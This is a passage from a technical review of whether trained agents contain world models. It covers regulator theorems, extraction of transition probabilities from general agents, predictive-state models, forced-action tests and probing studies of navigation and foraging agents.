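The first two pairs lead to each other forever, while the other two lead to an unacceptable temperature, so the regulating set is {(on, 2), (off, 3)}. The belief map interprets the thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the temperature is 2, and its "off" state as the belief that the temperature is 3.

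These beliefs are consistent. With the heater on, a thermostat that believes the temperature is 2 should expect it to rise to 3 and produce a high reading. The high reading switches the heater off, and "off" is the state that means 3. This belief rules out a low reading, so the update for one would be the empty set and the condition would hold automatically. The same reasoning works for "off".

The sensor can't distinguish 1 from 2, yet "on" means exactly 2. The loop makes this possible, because while the room alternates between 2 and 3, a low reading can only occur at 2. A probe trained on recordings of this cycle would always recover the exact temperature from the heater's state. But if someone opened a window and the room dropped to 1 with the heater on, both the probe and the belief map would still give 2. One step later the room would be at 2 and both would be correct again, although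 nothing in the thermostat would have recorded the error.

The beliefs also depend on what the observer wants from the room. If all four temperatures are acceptable, the observer can choose a larger regulating set, {(on, 1), (on, 2), (off, 3), (off, 4)}. "On" then means "1 or 2", although neither the thermostat nor the room has changed.

### A doorstop and a detective

A doorstop's job is to hold a door open. It has only one state, so ψ always assigns it the same belief, that the environment is somewhere in R. This satisfies the theorem however complicated the door and the draughts are. Virgo and colleagues call the model trivial because it doesn't depend on the doorstop's state in any interesting way, and doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

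At the other extreme they put a detective, who follows clues and rules out suspects. Here they expect the beliefs to change with each discovery and to reflect what the detective actually knows. They place Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's object-catching agent, which had looked like counterexamples to any such theorem, somewhere in between.

Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because a doorstop works without anyone building a model into it.

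In their view, the model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. The observer also chooses which environment the model represents. If a cleaning robot can cope with two different flats, an observer can interpret it as having a model of either.

But these choices don't make every interpretation possible. Nobody can consistently interpret the thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the temperature is exactly 3. If the thermostat starts in "on" with the room at 3, the temperature rises to 4, then falls to 3 and then to 2. The heater is then on again, so the belief would have to include 2. The patterns that permit some interpretations and rule out others are real properties of the coupled system.

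Given this theorem, it is unsurprising to find a belief map in a successful agent's network. One could approximate ψ by recording the agent's hidden states together with the states of its environment, then listing which environment states occur with each hidden state. A probe does something similar. It would be useful to measure how much ψ(x) changes with x, and to test whether ψ still holds when the agent starts somewhere unfamiliar.

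The theorem also assumes perfect success. Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random environments. Trainers could reasonably call a walking robot successful even if there is always some chance that a gust will knock it over, but no set of pairs would keep that robot upright forever.

### Regulation as compression

Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might reduce the observer's role by scoring interpretations numerically. Ruffini's theorem doesn't score interpretations, but it does attach a number to how much a regulator shares with its world. It treats both as computer programs, and measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with the regulator running than with its actions set to zero. Call this reduction in complexity Δ. Ruffini says that the regulator contains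 a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the description of the world's program, and writes M for the number of bits saved. The theorem is:

P(world and regulator | output) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the upper limit on the probability of that pair. So if a regulator greatly simplifies what happens, and it shares little information with the world, the pair is an unlikely explanation of the output.

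That probability comes from a prior that favours short programs, which may have little to do with how a robot was trained. A bolt that holds a door still in a gusty wind makes the door's movements much simpler but shares little information with the wind. Such cases are possible under the theorem, but improbable. No algorithm can compute the shortest program for every sequence, so researchers have to use an ordinary compression method instead. They could compress sensor logs recorded with a robot's controller on and with it off. A large difference in compressed size would be weak evidence of shared structure, and wouldn't show where in the network to find it.

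### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must have learned a model of the world if it can pursue many goals, rather than only one as a thermostat does. They present this as a challenge to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. For each state y and action a, such a model gives the probability of each possible next state y′, to within some error.

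The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state and chooses each action deterministically from its history and a goal.

The simplest goals specify a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. These combine into sequences, and a sequence's depth is its number of subgoals. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to judge which option is more likely to work.

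The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

### How to extract the model

The proof works by offering the agent bets and seeing which ones it takes. Suppose a robot stands near a slippery ramp, and driving forward gets it up the ramp 70% of the time. A researcher who can only watch the robot's actions wants to recover this number. The researcher gives it a goal with two alternatives:

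- turn left first, then attempt the ramp ten times and succeed at most k times
- turn right first, then attempt the ramp ten times and succeed more than k times

The first turn serves only to reveal which bet the robot has taken. The best achievable chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

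A perfect agent turns right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The researcher can repeat the test for every state, action and outcome until the model is complete.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would still have to switch at 7, because a wrong bet at 6 or 7 would cost it too much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, where p̂ is the estimate:

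|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt has two subgoals and the first turn adds one. For the ramp, the limit is about 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. With a hundred attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, it falls to about 0.05.

Rare events are an exception. If the robot got up the ramp only 1% of the time, the limit on the error for the same hundred attempts would also be about 1%, so the estimate could be zero. A capable agent may therefore have no model of unlikely outcomes, including important ones such as a fall down the stairs.

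The bets also show why Brooks's advice to keep looking at the world isn't enough here. The robot observes everything, but it has to turn left or right before it has ever attempted the ramp. It can learn where it is by looking again, but not how often it would succeed at the ramp.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the method may work under weaker assumptions than the proof requires.

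But these agents were model-based, meaning each learned a model of the environment and used it to choose its actions. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it provides no evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one.

### Which agents escape the theorem

Short-term goals don't require a world model in this sense. If the robot's only task is to be up the ramp after the next step, it needs to know that driving forward is the best action, but not whether it works 70% or 20% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect pursuit of such goals reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The agent's choices therefore can't narrow down the probabilities.

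The theorem also doesn't cover agents with a single goal. The robot that turns towards the brighter side takes no instructions, so we can't offer it a bet. The same is true of a walking policy trained on one reward. Such a policy might contain a world model, but this theorem gives no reason to expect one. The theorem is more relevant to robots that follow instructions, although we would still need to show that a given robot handles long sequences and weighs alternatives well enough.

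Even when the theorem applies, we learn little from it about what is inside the agent. An enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the assumptions. A researcher could extract accurate transition probabilities from the table, even though nothing in it predicts anything. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

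They also argue that a sufficiently general agent's activations must encode the model, since the policy depends on those activations. This is true of the network's responses to all its goals taken together, but it doesn't follow that the hidden state during one trip up the ramp contains the number 0.7, or that a linear probe could find it. If a probe fails, the model may be spread across the agent's responses to many goals.

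Unlike probing, their method needs no access to the network's weights or activations, and no second network that might compute the answer by itself. But if an agent plans poorly, its choices may not reflect all the information it encodes, so the method can miss information that a probe might find.

Richens and colleagues also worry about experiments that change an internal feature and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. They think these experiments risk circular reasoning, since an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. This seems overstated to me as a general objection, because a researcher can predict how the agent will act after the change, and the prediction can be wrong.

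### When the agent cannot see everything

Most robots see only part of their surroundings, and many policies choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet could achieve at least half the best possible success while revealing nothing about the world.

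Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't act at random. The researcher can ask the robot to choose between succeeding several times in a row and failing several times in a row, then vary the lengths of the two runs to find the probability. The agent has to be good at far fewer goals than when the bets involve counting successes.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for partial observability is strange. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals are defined by the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The agent needs its knowledge of the world only to choose its first action. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. A time limit might make the result false, because moving at random can take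 a very long time.

If the goals refer to observations instead, the result no longer holds. A robot whose camera shows the same grey image everywhere can satisfy any achievable goal about images without knowing anything about the rooms it passes through. Real robots are somewhere between this case and full observation, and Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities one could recover from such robots.

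## What a hidden state can be a model of

The theorems about successful agents concern models of the environment. But a hidden state could instead predict what the agent will do next, or a whole run of actions and observations, so a researcher who finds that it predicts well still has to work out what it predicts. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines these possibilities exactly.

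### Environment, agent and joint models

Let h be a history, the complete record of an agent's past actions and observations. Different histories can lead to the same predictions. A model can group these histories and store only the group without making its predictions worse. Each group is a predictive state, which the field calls a "causal state." Which histories belong together depends on what the model has to predict. Below, a is a sequence of future actions and s is a sequence of future observations.

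An environment model predicts observations from actions. It treats two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for what the agent would observe, whatever it did next:

P(s | a, h) = P(s | a, h′) for every a and s

An environment model covers even actions that the agent would never choose. If a robot always turns back at closed doors, the model still needs separate states for a locked door and an unlocked one, because pushing them would have different results.

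An agent model predicts actions from observations. Two histories are equivalent if the agent would respond in the same way to anything it might observe next:

P(a | s, h) = P(a | s, h′) for every s and a

Here a starts one step later than s, because each action responds to the observation before it.

A joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when this particular agent runs in this particular environment. Nobody supplies either of them from outside:

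P(a, s | h) = P(a, s | h′) for every a and s

The robot never pushes the door, so if the lock affects nothing else, the joint model can use one state for locked and unlocked doors.

The mathematics is older than this application. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extended it from processes that run by themselves to systems that turn an input into an output. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) used it to simplify the simulated worlds in which people test AI agents. Their work involves only models of the environment.

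### A hidden bit and a noisy sensor

Baltieri and colleagues use an environment with a single hidden bit, 0 or 1, to show how far the models can differ. The agent can either reset the bit, which replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, or hold it, which leaves it unchanged. After either action, a sensor reports the bit, but it gives the wrong value with some probability, say 0.2.

Let p be the probability that the bit is 1, given the history. The easiest way to update p is through the odds, p/(1 − p). A reset returns the odds to 1. Each reading of 1 then multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each reading of 0 divides them by 4. If the sensor reads 1 after a reset, the odds are 4 and p is 0.8. If the agent holds and the sensor reads 1 again, the odds are 16 and p is 0.941. A third 1 makes p 0.985. A run of zeros after a reset gives 0.2, 0.059 and 0.015.

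If the agent holds, the chance that the next reading is 1 is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Histories with different values of p therefore belong to different environment states. An agent could hold for any number of steps, and each further matching reading gives a new value of p, so the environment model has infinitely many states.

A controller that holds at most twice after each reset gets at most three readings of the same bit, so p can take only seven values: 0.015, 0.059, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.941 and 0.985. The controller in the paper holds once after each reset, and holds a second time only if the reading after the first hold was 1. It never gets three zeros in a row from the same bit, so p never reaches 0.015.

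The agent model of this controller has three states, because the controller is about to reset, to hold for the first time, or to hold for the second time. The joint model has five:

| Next action | p | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| reset | any value | 50% |
| first hold | 0.2 | 32% |
| first hold | 0.8 | 68% |
| second hold | 0.5 | 50% |
| second hold | 0.941 | 76% |

Just before a reset, p does not affect what will happen, because the coin toss will replace the bit. The joint model therefore has one state for all the histories that end there. The environment model separates them by p, because the agent could have held instead of resetting.

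### Leaving out actions that never happen

For a single step, a joint model's prediction is a product of two factors:

P(a, s | h) = P(a | h) × P(s | a, h)

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the first factor, P(a | h), the self-model and the second the environment model. Dividing the joint probability by P(a | h) gives the environment's response to an action, but only if the agent has some chance of taking that action. Baltieri and colleagues call such actions supported.

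They define a support-restricted environment model, which uses this division for supported actions. Given any other action, the model outputs a failure symbol at that step and every later one.

The joint model determines this restricted model. Two histories with the same joint state have the same P(a, s | h) and the same P(a | h), so the same actions are possible after both, and each of those actions leads to each observation with the same probability. After any step that can occur, the two longer histories again have the same joint state, so the argument repeats. The restricted model therefore never has to separate histories that the joint model groups together, and it has at most one more state than the joint model, a failure state. In the noisy-bit example, it has six states.

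The restricted environment model can also have fewer states than the joint model. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left nine times in ten after one history and once in ten after another, and the two cases are otherwise the same. The joint model needs two states to predict the turns, but the restricted environment model needs only one, because each turn leads to the same place after either history.

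No such result holds for the unrestricted environment model. Before a reset, the chance that a hold would have produced a 1 ranges from 24% to 79%, depending on the history, and the joint model has discarded the information needed to determine it.

### Compact states in trained policies

A policy trained on its own experience learns mostly from the results of actions it tends to take. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned this way may describe the loop between the agent and its environment rather than how the environment would respond to other actions. Such a representation would not be a world model in the sense used so far, which requires predictions about actions the agent would not take.

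A probe could easily fail to detect the difference. In the noisy-bit example, the joint state determines p exactly whenever the controller is about to hold, which is 60% of the time. A probe tested on those steps would recover p perfectly from a hidden state that contained only the joint state.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the same problem in networks that people train to predict the next camera image from the current one and an action. If the training data come from an expert who chooses action a with probability π(a | now), a network can fit the data by learning only the expert's average result:

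P(next | now) = Σ P(next | now, a) π(a | now)

The right-hand side sums over all actions, so the prediction no longer depends on which action the network receives. In the Push-T task, the agent pushes a block to a target position, and an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues found that a network trained on such data responded less to changes in the action where the expert had strong habits. The network then did badly at Avoid-T, in which the agent must keep away from the block, although the training data had included each position and each movement separately. Predictors that received true positions instead of images also got worse when the goals changed, so poor vision can't fully explain the failures.

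Networks can also drop facts about the environment that never affect their own choices. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, trained recurrent networks to imitate an expert controlling a robot arm. The arm handles an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses, which changes how the arm moves but never which action the expert chooses. Identifying one mass out of 512 takes nine bits, but the networks kept at most 0.04 bits about the mass while grasping and still succeeded in 91% to 99% of closed-loop trials. However, they learned by imitation, and their training penalised them for using memory. An ordinary recurrent policy is under less pressure to discard information and may keep much that it doesn't need.

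### A test with forced actions

To find out whether a hidden state models the environment or only the loop, a researcher can make the agent do something it normally wouldn't. In the noisy-bit example, the moment to intervene is just before a reset. The controller can arrive there with these histories:

| Readings of the current bit | Share of cases | p | Chance that a forced hold reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
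| 0, 0 | 34% | 0.059 | 24% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 8% | 0.2 | 32% |
| 1, 0 | 16% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 0 | 16% | 0.8 | 68% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 26% | 0.985 | 79% |

A hidden state that contains only the joint state is the same in every row, so the best prediction from it is the average, 50%. Predictions from a hidden state that keeps p could match the last column.

For a robot policy in a simulator, the test could run as follows:

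1. Run the agent normally and stop at moments when it would almost certainly take one particular action. Save the simulator's state and the agent's hidden state.
2. From each saved moment, carry out the usual action in one run and an unusual but possible action in another. Record the next observation in both.
3. For each action, train a small decoder to predict that observation from the saved hidden state. Train a second decoder on the agent's recent history and a third on its current observation alone.
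4. Compare the decoders on moments that none of them has seen.

The history decoder shows how well the history can predict the results of actions. If the hidden state predicts the results of usual actions as well as the history does, but predicts the results of forced actions no better than the current observation does, it is probably a state of the loop. The test works only at moments when the history affects what the forced action would do.

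A good prediction from the hidden state would be weaker evidence. The decoder learns from the forced runs what a hold does, so it could predict well even if the network only stored some old readings and never used them for prediction. To test whether the network uses them, one could let the policy continue after the forced action. Suppose the agent also has to bet on the bit. The sensor reads 0 twice, the researcher forces a hold where the controller would have reset, and the sensor then reads 1. The correct value of p is 0.2, so the agent should bet on 0. A network that treats this reading as the first after a reset would have p at 0.8 and bet on 1. The test is fair only if the network receives the action that the motors actually carried out, because otherwise even a perfect environment model would make this mistake.

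Waiting until the agent happens to do something unusual isn't enough, because it may have had a reason for doing it. Suppose a robot brakes only when it sees ice. In its records, braking often comes before skidding, so a model that leaves out the ice might predict that braking on a dry floor causes a skid. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that models of only part of the observation can be wrong in this way and mislead planning. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a related error in which an agent takes its own actions as evidence about its task. The paper concludes that a model must treat those actions as interventions. The error doesn't arise if no hidden factor influences both the actions and the observations.

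Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, ran a similar test on six robot world models trained on expert demonstrations. They gave the models the expert's actions and four other kinds: expert actions from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions chosen by learned policies, and feasible actions from across the whole range. A simulator executed the same actions to provide the true outcomes. All six models predicted the path of the robot's grippers less accurately on the four other kinds, and the share of their videos with visual defects rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Training on a wider range of actions helped, roughly halving the overall error of a model called Motus.

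The errors can also be biased toward success. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested four released robot world models and found that their predictions changed little when the actions changed, and that they predicted success for actions that failed. On a physical arm, 90% of predictions for failing actions still resembled success after further training on successful demonstrations alone. Training that included verified failures reduced this to 33%.

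These models were built to predict. The closest evidence from a reinforcement-learning agent concerns MuZero, which plans with a model it learns during training. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) found that this model has trouble evaluating policies it hasn't seen. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions for which the model is more accurate. A model-free policy has no predictions to check, so a researcher has to rely on the decoder.

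### From ideal states to real networks

Predictive states are idealised. Two histories share a predictive state only if they give exactly the same probabilities for observations over an unlimited future. The theory also assumes a finite number of possible actions and observations, and a process whose statistics don't change with time. A trained network only approximates its task, and the framework does not imply that training will produce any of these states.

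The definition of support also separates actions that never happen from all others, however rare. Suppose the controller mistakenly holds one time in a thousand when it should reset. Holds of any length then have some probability, so every value of p matters, and the joint model goes from five states to infinitely many. But a network that kept using five would lose almost no accuracy. Policies that explore at random may give every action some probability. The restricted and unrestricted environment models are then the same in theory, even though the policy has hardly any experience of many actions. For such a policy, it is more useful to ask how predictions get worse as actions become rarer than which actions have support.

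A hidden state might also fit none of the definitions. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent policy's best action depends only on how its expected future reward would change with the state of the environment, so the policy need not keep the rest of its belief about the environment.

A network that learns from a closed loop can still represent the agent separately from its surroundings, though. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the joint behaviour of simple simulated agents that respond to one another, and found separate beliefs about each agent in the activations. Those networks only observed the interaction, so it is still unknown whether a policy that takes part in an interaction also represents itself separately from its environment.

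Information can also be stored outside the state that a researcher measures. In a task that required two bits, Li and colleagues found only 1.06 bits in a compressed readout of one recurrent network. The rest of the network's state held the remainder. They point out that a policy can also store information in the robot's pose. If it does, the hidden state could fail the forced-action test even though the robot as a whole has the information.

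## Reading information out of the hidden state

Testing what a probe can read from a hidden state is much easier than establishing that the state models the environment. A probe might read where the agent is, where it has been, or whether there is a wall ahead. Several groups have tested this in navigating agents, and how much their results mean depends largely on what they compared the probe with.

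### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, a researcher takes a finished agent, freezes its weights and lets it act in a simulator. At each step the researcher saves the hidden state hₜ and the true value yₜ of some quantity, such as the agent's position. A linear probe estimates that quantity as A hₜ + b. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting such a probe, chooses the weights A and the constant b that minimise

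Σ (yₜ − A hₜ − b)² + α‖A‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength with α. The penalty is useful because some hidden units barely change during an episode. Without the penalty, the probe could give those units huge weights that fit the training data by accident.

The hidden state usually changes little from one step to the next, so splitting time steps at random into training and test sets for the probe gives almost every test state a near-copy in the training data. Holding out whole episodes is safer, and holding out whole buildings that are new to both the agent and the probe is safer still.

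Even a low error on held-out data doesn't show that the agent learned to keep the information in its hidden state. To check that, the researcher has to train the same kind of probe on other inputs:

| Input to the probe | What equal accuracy would mean |
|---|---|
| The current observation | The sensors already supply the information, so it takes no memory |
| The hidden state of an untrained network on the same path | A recurrent network would hold the information without learning anything |
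| The number of steps since the start | The agent's runs are so alike that a clock is enough |
| The agent's last few actions | A short record of moves is enough |

An untrained network is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because its random connections still mix recent inputs into the hidden state. Recent actions can be an even stronger baseline. In a grid where each move shifts the agent by one square, the last 20 moves add up to its exact displacement over those steps, unless something blocked it.

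*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict the frames of Atari games. The scores below are for linear probes on Breakout. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | Untrained network | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | 0.999 | −1.14 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
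| Game score | 1.000 | −1.18 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | −1.21 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | −1.22 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The probes recover the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly from both networks, but also from the raw pixels, so these results don't show what training added. If the untrained network had been the only baseline, it would have looked as if the networks had learned to represent the paddle.

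A person can see the ball's position in the pixels, but a linear probe can't extract it from them. The trained networks convert it into a form the probe can read. In IRIS, most of this conversion happens before any prediction. A probe on the component that compresses single frames already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the component that predicts the next frame scores only 0.85.

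### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own motion. The agents moved through 3D copies of real houses by stepping forward 25 centimetres, turning 10 degrees or stopping. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates, its position and heading relative to the start, and its last action. It had no camera or touch sensor, so it could detect a wall only by trying to move through it. Training rewarded the agents for approaching and reaching the goal and included no mapping objective.

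In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of trials. Their efficiency score was 62.9%, where always taking the shortest path would score 100%. A hand-written rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46%, even though the researchers supplied the better direction at each wall.

Agents without memory almost never reached their destination. To find out how far back memory mattered, Wijmans and colleagues cleared an agent's memory and rebuilt it from only the most recent observations. Performance improved as they included more steps, up to about 1,000, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. They acknowledge that this measure of memory length is imprecise, because the agent might have acted differently if it had started from the later point.

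A linear probe on the agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compared this with random guessing, at 50%, but the last two observations would be a harder baseline to beat, because if the agent's last action was a step forward and its position hardly changed, it must have hit something.

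They then trained a larger, nonlinear decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering everything within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, meaning the area common to both divided by the total area covered by either. The average overlap was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks moved along the same paths. Where an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second one parallel to it, as in a corridor. They point out that such guesses rely partly on what the decoder had learned about houses. I would also have liked to see a decoder that received only the agent's path, since every spot where the agent stood must be free floor.

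The same method gave inconclusive results for agents with a depth camera. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network scored higher on accuracy averaged over free and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). Brooks might have expected this, because an agent that can look again has less need to store a detailed map.

A further experiment tested whether the memory helped with navigation. Once an agent had reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues copied its memory into a second blind agent at the starting point and sent that agent to the same goal. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, 13 points more than second agents given an empty memory or one from an untrained network. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut across floor that the first agent had never crossed. The memory was just as useful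 for the journey back.

This is better evidence than a decoded floor plan, because the memory improved the second agent's behaviour. But the second agent was itself trained to use such memories, so we can't be sure that the first agent used the same information in the same way. Decoders that estimated the first agent's past positions made larger errors for detours than for the rest of the route, which suggests that the network kept mainly what helped it reach the goal.

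### Information that untrained networks also hold

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) introduced iSEE, a system for probing camera-equipped agents. They studied agents that search a room for a named object and agents that go to given coordinates. Each agent had a recurrent network with 512 hidden units. Their probes were sets of decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear relationships.

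Good agents seldom bump into things or retrace their steps, so their runs contain few examples of either. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore had a person create paths with deliberate collisions and detours, and moved every network, trained or untrained, along them. This open-loop replay makes the networks easy to compare, but the hidden states come from paths the agents would not have taken.

The better of the two object-searching agents found its target in 46% of trials. Probes on its hidden state predicted whether the floor ahead was free, whether the target was visible and whether the agent had been in a place before, all more accurately than probes on untrained networks. The agents that went to coordinates had much higher success rates, 88% and 93%. But probes on untrained networks predicted free floor in every direction for that task too.

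Dwivedi and colleagues disabled one sensor at a time. With only the camera, probes predicted free floor as well from an untrained recurrent network attached to a standard image-recognition network as from the trained agent. Without this untrained baseline, the trained agent's result would have looked like a learned memory of the room. With only the position sensor, the probes did best for the floor behind the agent. If the agent's distance to the target has just changed, it must have moved, so the place it came from must be free.

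Dwivedi and colleagues also silenced hidden units by fixing each at its average activity. The results they describe come from silencing groups of units, although their abstract mentions masking individual neurons. In the object-searching agent, silencing the ten units that contributed most to predicting the target's visibility harmed efficiency far more than silencing 50 random units. Silencing the units that best predicted free floor made the agent less efficient but more successful. They suggest it may have explored more.

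In an agent that navigated to given coordinates, silencing 50 of the units that best predicted unobstructed floor had almost no effect. The information could be read from those units, but either the agent didn't need it or other units also encoded it.

Silencing the 50 units that best predicted the same agent's distance from the start made it fail almost completely. Six of those units were also among the best predictors of the distance to the target, and silencing only those six caused a drastic drop in performance. The failure may not mean that the agent navigates by tracking how far it has come, since a unit that predicts one quantity can matter to the agent for a different reason.

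### Foraging in a large arena

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that have to stay alive rather than reach a single goal. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it, about 1% of the arena. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where it has been eating, so it has to move on and come back later. At each step it earns 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below half.

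The main agent has a recurrent network with 512 hidden units and no component built to predict the environment. In a new arena, it first walked in widening loops around its starting point, and later returned by fairly direct routes to places where it had found food. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a feedforward one, agents often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The task evidently requires memory, but this comparison doesn't show what the memory contains.

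The researchers trained ridge probes to read the agent's past and future positions from the 512 units, with a separate probe for each number of steps back or ahead. They trained the probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%. The chance level was a guess based on the agent's average displacement. They present the errors only in graphs, which show that probes for position relative to the starting point beat this guess up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. Probes for position relative to the agent itself did no better than chance. For each agent, the same probe worked across many arenas, probably because the size and orientation of the grid never change.

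They also examined how agents chose which food patch to revisit, with a statistical model of 7,978 decisions by five agents. A positive coefficient means that a higher value made the agents more likely to choose a patch:

| Property of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Recency of last visit | −0.60 |
| Cows seen there | +0.53 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its own position | +0.09 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.09 |
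| Previous eating | −0.08 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 |
| Previous drinking | +0.01 (not significant) |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agents preferred recently visited patches, which fits the negative coefficient if the variable counts steps since the last visit. They also describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent more time, although the coefficient for time spent is negative in their table.

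They interpret these choices as guided by memory and several goals at once. That may be right, but the model omits the distance to each patch. A patch the agent left recently is usually close, so the largest coefficient may partly reflect a habit of going to the nearest food. They also treat each decision as made 50 steps before the agent eats, when it may already be heading for the food.

### When training supplies the position

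The ForageWorld agents in the main decoding results were trained not only to choose actions but also to output their position relative to the start, with a squared-error loss on that output. The position output came from the same 512 units that the probes later used, so a probe that finds the current position in those units mostly confirms that the extra training worked.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained agents without this objective. Probes on these agents recovered past and future positions no better than chance. The agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their patterns of movement changed little.

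The researchers infer that reward alone did not lead the network to encode the agent's position. A failed linear probe can't establish that, because the network might encode position in a format that only a nonlinear probe could read. The agents might also find their way back by other means, such as remembering a series of turns or recognizing familiar surroundings. Agents can forage in much the same way whether or not a linear probe can find their coordinates.

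Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar effect of extra objectives in agents trained to find a hidden platform in a square arena. Some agents also had to identify which quarter of the arena they were in or which wall they faced. Objectives that required knowledge of location or direction led to more units that responded to location or direction. Agents with more direction-sensitive units took direct routes more often.

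The blind agents had no such objective, but they received their exact position as an input at every step. So neither they nor the ForageWorld agents with decodable positions had to learn from reward alone to work out where they were. The blind agents did learn from reward to remember the obstacles they had met.

### World knowledge in a value function

Many reinforcement-learning methods train both a policy and a second output, the value function or critic, which estimates the total future reward from the current situation. Training uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) asked whether a critic learns how the agent's world works.

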